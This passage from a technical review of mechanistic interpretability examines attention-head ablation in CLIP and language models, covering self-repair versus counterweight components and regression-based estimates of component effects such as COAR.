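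The results differ for other kinds of images. Three of the 12 overlapping subsets in ReCoS, a retrieval benchmark, are made of artificial images, such as screenshots of computer code, formulas and Chinese words on a plain background. The table gives Recall@1 for the ViT-B.

| ReCoS subsets | Intact | Genetic | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine subsets of natural images (mean) | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
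| matching code with an explanation of it | 27.7 | 20.3 | 22.3 |
| numerical calculation | 21.0 | 21.3 | 18.3 |
| translating text in the image | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The loss comes mainly from the code images, where suppressing the heads chosen by the genetic search lowers the score by more than a quarter, from 27.7 to 20.3. Translation scores were already too low in the intact model to reveal much. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the difference between these images and the COCO photographs, and to tasks that need reasoning CLIP never learned. But the intact model lacks that reasoning too, so its absence can't explain the drop. Some of the suppressed heads must have been useful for these images, at least in combination. They don't simply read text, because suppressing the same set raised the score from 77.0 to 81.3 on a ReCoS subset that tests reading in natural images.

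These heads are therefore better described as unsuited to captions of everyday photographs than as harmful. A typical COCO caption mentions an old woman on a bench beside a large teddy bear, but not the country where the picture was taken. A head that encodes the country makes image vectors differ in ways the captions don't, so suppressing it should help retrieval. But Madasu and colleagues found that disabling location heads made CLIP worse at naming the country. Running TextSpan on the suppressed heads would show whether they tend to encode things that captions leave out.

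When Lin and colleagues varied $\beta$ in the genetic search on Chinese-CLIP, mean recall was highest at 0.1 and declined when they reduced the patches' influence further. The heads evidently still contributed something useful at a tenth of their normal weighting. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that a head may hurt on some images and help on others, which a fixed set of suppressed heads can't account for.

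### Self-repair

In the two-head example, the second head sends the same output whether or not the first one is there. A later head could also change its output in response to the ablation. Researchers who study language models call such compensation self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{score} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

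If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer, and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues estimated how much later layers compensate when a whole layer of their Chinchilla model is ablated. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of what the answer had lost. At layer 23 of 32, the removed direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the later layers' response across 1,209 prompts. After ablations early in the network, more of the compensation came from other attention layers. After ablations at layer 23, almost all of it came from late MLPs lowering the preferred answer's score less than usual.

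Single heads behave less predictably. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that many late heads in several model families show self-repair on ordinary text, but the amount varies greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeds the head's direct effect, so the prediction improves when a helpful head is missing. A gain after suppressing a head in the CLIP sweep therefore doesn't prove that the head was pushing the answer in the wrong direction, because later components may have overcompensated.

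#### Backup or standing opposition

McGrath and colleagues speculate that networks compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use because training may occasionally break components, which would reward robustness. Another possible explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves a running guess. If an earlier head has not done its part, a later head that can do the same job does it instead. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* offers some evidence for this hypothesis but also reports heads that don't seem to have such a backup.

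*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the later component usually opposes the earlier one even in the intact model, rather than switching on after the ablation. On this view, removing the earlier component's signal also removes the opposition to it. The paper calls such a later component a counterweight.

Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of the right answer, but ablating it lowers the score by only 2. A backup and a counterweight can both produce this result:

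| Ablated | Score if the later component is a backup | Score if it is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| the head | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| the later component | 5 | 5 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

Ablating only the later component distinguishes the two cases. The score does not change if that component is an idle backup, but rises from 2 to 5 if it is a counterweight.

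The paper's own test varies how much of the signal is missing. Four instruction-tuned language models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is their normal value, −1 is their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the verdict at that dose. A component that switches on after a loss should stay flat at first and then rise. The contributions instead came close to a straight line,

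$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means the component supports the verdict more as the core signal weakens. For example, with $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. An ablation would show a rise of 3, although the relation between the two components never changed.

Of 81 later directions in the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases checked, much less than in the earlier study of single heads.

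This is good evidence for standing opposition in that task, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. The paper chose its directions because they write words related to truth and falsity, and it measured a single answer position. The lines flatten beyond $\lambda = -1$, and within the natural range other smooth curves might fit as well. The paper also tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences with a name, where earlier work had reported backup heads. Seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

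A component with a positive $\mathrm{own}_r$ also supports the right answer when the core signal is gone, as a backup should. The two accounts differ on whether the response has a threshold, but they can agree on whether the component helps after an ablation.

#### No test in vision transformers

No published study appears to have tested whether other heads in a vision transformer compensate when one is ablated. Gandelsman and colleagues suggested such self-repair as an explanation for their neuron results in CLIP but didn't test it. All the measurements above come from language models and may not hold for CLIP or DINO, which differ from those models in training, size and output.

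McGrath and colleagues' experiment on Chinchilla would be easy to repeat on single heads in CLIP. The last layer would make a useful control, because only one MLP and the final normalisation could compensate for ablating its heads. The large effects of last-layer heads in the Chinese-CLIP sweep could reflect a lack of compensation, but the large direct effects of late heads would explain them equally well.

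### Fitting effects from joint ablations

Instead of ablating components one at a time, one can ablate many at random, repeat this often and estimate each one's effect by regression. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version COAR. For each image, they record the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong one under many random ablations, then fit

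$$\hat f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if component $i$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The coefficient $w_i$ estimates what the component adds to the margin.

COAR uses components smaller than heads. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, these are 82,944 rows of weight matrices, and each of 200,000 runs sets a random 5% of them to zero. In a ResNet-50 with 22,720 convolutional filters, COAR's predictions for new random ablations had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true margins, compared with 0.34 for adding up single-filter effects. COAR also did better than single ablations on the vision transformer. Single effects therefore predict poorly what happens when many components are removed at once, though a correlation of 0.65 also leaves much of the variation unexplained.

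What the coefficients mean depends on how much one ablates. Written with $x_1$ and $x_2$, accuracy in the opening example is

$$50 + 40x_1 + 40x_2 - 40x_1x_2$$

If each head is missing independently with probability $p$, linear regression gives each a coefficient of $40p$, because removing one head matters only when the other is also missing. The coefficient is 2 when 5% of the components are missing and 20, the Shapley value, when half are missing. Regression on light random damage can therefore still make duplicated heads look unimportant, while heavy damage pushes the network further from normal operation.

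#### Editing CLIP with the fitted effects

Shah and colleagues used COAR to find the components that make a CLIP ViT-B/16 vulnerable to misleading text. They compared 15 pairs of images, with and without added words, and looked for the components whose estimated effects differed most. Setting 300 of these to zero (0.4% of the model's components) raised accuracy on new pictures with artificial text from 51% to 89%. Accuracy on photographs with real written labels rose from 54% to 86%, and accuracy on pictures without text was unaffected.

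These are large gains from very few examples, but the dataset has only 180 images, and the intact model already gets 95% right without added text. Dyslexify's figures on ImageNet-100 come from a harder task. The edit also removes single weight rows, so it doesn't show whether the text passes through a few heads or many.

#### Regression on whole heads

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, adapted the method to attention heads. They studied ten models that answer questions about pictures, using the task of naming the main object in a photograph. They ablated heads in the language model rather than the image encoder. These heads carry information from image tokens to text tokens.

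Ablating heads one at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the ten models, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score. However, a regression on joint ablations explained, on average, more than 77% of the variance in that score in every model.

Kim and colleagues then used the coefficients to examine how many heads one must restore, starting with all of them ablated, to recover 80% of the score, and how many one must remove from the intact model to bring the score below 20%. In the example with two interchangeable heads, restoring either head is enough to recover the answer, but both must be removed to eliminate it. In the real models, too, removing the answer took many more heads than restoring it, and the difference grew with model size. This is direct evidence of redundancy, which neither single ablations nor a list of coefficients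 could provide. Kim and colleagues also found that heads with high attention to the image didn't necessarily contribute much to the answer.

The same two counts would be informative for CLIP's image encoder. A regression could also include a product term for each pair of heads. A negative coefficient, like the −40 above, would indicate that the two heads duplicate each other, and a positive one would indicate that they depend on each other. A ViT-B has 10,296 pairs of heads, but the 48 heads in its last four layers, which supply most of CLIP's direct effects, form only 1,128.
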